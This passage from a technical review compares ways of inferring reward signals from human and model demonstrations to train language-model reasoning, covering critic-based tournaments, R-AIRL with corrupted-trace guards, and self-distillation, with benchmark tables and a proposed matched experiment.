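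The critic seems to learn something about correctness. At test time, it ran a knockout tournament among the target model's own answers, with no expert answer for comparison. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 57.8% with one answer to 63.4% with four and 68.4% with sixteen. On mathematical answers, the critic was evidently less biased than the log-ratio reward in the earlier example, where choosing among more solutions at first lowered accuracy.

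*Escaping the Verifier* also reports results with one part of the method removed at a time. On DeepMath, the smallest model scored 41.3% with the full method and 36.9% when the critic judged each answer alone instead of alongside the expert's. It scored 38.6% without the tie option, 35.4% without the old practice pairs, and 35.9% when the critic didn't reason, which is about the same as SFT. Without reasoning, the critic declared a tie every time, so the target model had nothing to learn from. These figures have a standard deviation of nearly two points, so their order means little. The critic couldn't read the target model's reasoning in any of the tests, so they don't measure how much hiding it helped.

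Poetry is the only one of the three tasks with human-written demonstrations. Hiding the reasoning doesn't stop the critic from relying on style in this task, because the whole poem is the answer. The critic might learn to recognise an unusual line break as easily as a good image. Style is also part of what makes a poem good, so it's unclear what the critic should ignore. The rewards oscillated during training, and the tie reward of 0.5 gave the critic no incentive to call a tie when two poems were equally good. GPT-5 both wrote the prompts and judged the results, so ratings by human readers would be a useful check.

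### When the critic reads the reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces R-AIRL, whose critic takes whole traces as input. The critic estimates the probability D that a token belongs to a good trace, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). The *dense* version scores every token, the *interval* version every fifteenth token, and the *sparse* version only the last.

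According to the paper, a critic trained to separate expert traces from model traces would learn style. R-AIRL therefore uses expert traces as positive examples, along with model traces that reach the same answer as the expert. The negative examples are model traces with other answers and deliberately corrupted expert traces. For GSM8K, a program corrupts the expert traces by altering numbers, flipping arithmetic signs or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For the other datasets, ChatGPT writes plausible arguments for wrong options in the format of the original traces.

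This should help a lot in principle. Suppose again that experts are terse 90% of the time and the model 10%, regardless of correctness. If expert and model traces contribute equally to each side, half the texts on both sides are terse, and the critic can no longer use length to tell the sides apart.

The researchers tested these guards by training Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, where people wrote the demonstrations. They also measured how often a correct trace gets a higher reward than a wrong one (50% would be random). Each row adds to the one above it.

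| Guards for the critic | Accuracy after training | Correct trace scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 62 |
| Model traces sorted by answer | 56 | 77 |
| Altered numbers | 58 | 78 |
| Swapped numbers | 56 | 84 |
| Flipped signs | 56 | 85 |

Adding all the guards raised the reward's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.54 and lowered its correlation with format from 0.28 to 0.11. The result without guards is the most direct evidence that a reward inferred from human solutions can depend more on their form than on whether they are right. The experiment used only one small model and one dataset, but the 25-point difference in accuracy is too large to be due to chance.

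However, the guard that raised accuracy is an answer filter. The paper calls it verifier-free because the reference answer comes with the demonstration, but on GSM8K the check is the same as STaR's. The corruptions don't require checking the answers in the model's traces. They made the reward better at ranking traces but hardly changed what the model learned from that reward.

The next table gives accuracy (in per cent) for the sparse version, which was generally the most reliable. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and MedReason contains medical questions. Language models wrote the demonstrations for both, and doctors checked the quality of the medical ones.

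| Dataset and author of its traces | Target model | SFT | R-AIRL, sparse | Known answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, people | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, people | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, people | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, models | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, models | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, models | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
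| MedReason, models | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, models | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, models | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat SFT by 14 to 16 points when people had written the traces. When models had written them, the difference ranged from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 3.9. SFT on human traces may be unusually harmful, and a reward with guards against style may avoid that harm. But the other two datasets are also multiple-choice, so a guess is more likely to match the expert's answer on them than on GSM8K, which would weaken the reward.

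The comparison lacks scores for the untrained models, so R-AIRL's gains over SFT on GSM8K may come largely from damaging the models less. In *Know When You're Wrong*, a Qwen3-4B model solved 92.5% of GSM8K questions before fine-tuning, slightly more than the 90.4% reported here after R-AIRL. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B solved 3.1% after SFT and 3.8% after sparse R-AIRL, while Qu and colleagues measured 48.1% for an untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Different limits on answer length may explain much of that gap, but neither result suggests that the model learned new mathematics from the inferred reward.

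Dense rewards were less stable. Qwen2.5-7B trained with the dense reward scored 38.4% on GSM8K, far below SFT. In some runs the reward kept rising while accuracy didn't, which the researchers attribute to the critic misjudging individual tokens.

A dense reward can still help locate errors. The researchers changed one number or operator in a correct GSM8K trace and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. For Llama-3.1-8B, the drop came within one token of the error in 65.8% of cases, 54 percentage points above chance. But the critic's training data included altered numbers and flipped signs, which are much the same errors. Finding a step that uses an unjustified assumption would be a harder test.

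### A model that teaches itself from the demonstration

Another approach, from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), needs no critic and uses two copies of the same model. The *teacher* copy has a demonstration c in its prompt and an instruction to answer in its own way, including its thinking. The *student* copy sees only the question x and writes a response. At every token of that response, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

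Shenfeld and colleagues show that this can be read as reward inference, with the reward

r(y) = log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x)

This is the log-ratio reward with the distribution of human texts replaced by the model's own distribution after it has read a demonstration. In the earlier factoring example, suppose the model gives 15 a probability of 0.05 as the first number of the pair, and 0.6 once it has seen the solution. Choosing 15 then gives a reward of log 12, or about 2.5. A connecting word that has a probability of 0.3 either way has a reward of zero. The model's usual phrasing largely cancels out, so the reward mainly reflects what the demonstration changed.

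The reading depends on the teacher behaving like the best policy close to the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task of choosing the right software tool. The model solved 42% of the examples alone and 100% when given the demonstrations. The teacher's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The reading fits the theory better than the practice, because the equivalence does not hold for the training objective that worked best.

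On chemistry questions, the method beat SFT on the same demonstrations by four points at 7 billion parameters and seven at 14 billion. At 3 billion it did worse than SFT because the model was too weak to make good use of a demonstration. On medical questions whose demonstrations contained no reasoning traces, Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 31.2% before training, 23.5% after SFT and 43.7% after self-distillation. SFT shortened its responses from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, while self-distillation shortened them only to 4,180, so the model could learn from the demonstrations without becoming as brief as they were.

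An ablation on the tool task helps separate the effect of wording from that of on-policy training. SFT on teacher-written responses worked better than SFT on the original demonstrations, consistent with the earlier experiments with rewritten solutions. Training on the student's own responses with token-by-token guidance from the teacher worked better still, so rewording the demonstrations gave only part of the benefit.

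The student still picks up some of the teacher's style. Copying the teacher, it sometimes opened with "Based on the text..." although it had been given no text. Shenfeld and colleagues fixed this by ignoring the first few tokens in training, which they call a heuristic.

A less visible problem affects any trace written with the answer in view. A teacher given the factors may name 15 and −8 without searching for them, and the reward then favours skipping the search. Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's traces on the tool task and found the reasoning valid in all of them, but valid reasoning can still leave out the search. They also found it hard to make a model reason at length if it didn't already. The reward depends on a demonstration for each question, so it can't score answers to questions without one.

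Two other groups proposed the same algorithm independently, and *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) sets out a theory of self-distillation and SFT.

### The same questions with two sets of demonstrations

None of these experiments infers separate rewards from human-written and model-written traces for the same questions. R-AIRL used both kinds of trace, but on datasets that also differ in subject, difficulty and answer format, so we can't tell from its results whether who wrote the traces made a difference.

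The missing experiment could reuse the design of the matched ReST-EM test, with one correct human solution and one correct model solution for each question. Researchers would infer a reward from each set with the same method, train the same target model with each reward, and also run SFT on each set. Suppose SFT gave 40% with the human solutions and 46% with the model solutions. If both rewards gave about 46%, reward inference would have removed whatever made the human text a poor training target. If the six-point gap remained, the reward inferred from the human solutions would have the same problem. A third set of paraphrased human solutions would show how much of any gap came from wording.

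The critic would need the reasoning as input, because a critic like RARO's, which is given only final answers, would receive the same answers from both sets. R-AIRL's answer check would also have to be turned off, since it would add the same information about correctness to both rewards and could hide a difference between them.

If the model-written set were self-generated, the derivation of ReST-EM implies that the log-ratio reward would be −log p(O = 1 | x) for every correct trace and minus infinity for every wrong one, regardless of style. Here p(O = 1 | x) is the model's chance of solving the question. Reward inference would therefore only recover the filter that had selected the traces. To learn more, the researchers would need demonstrations from a person or another model, whose traces also differ in style.
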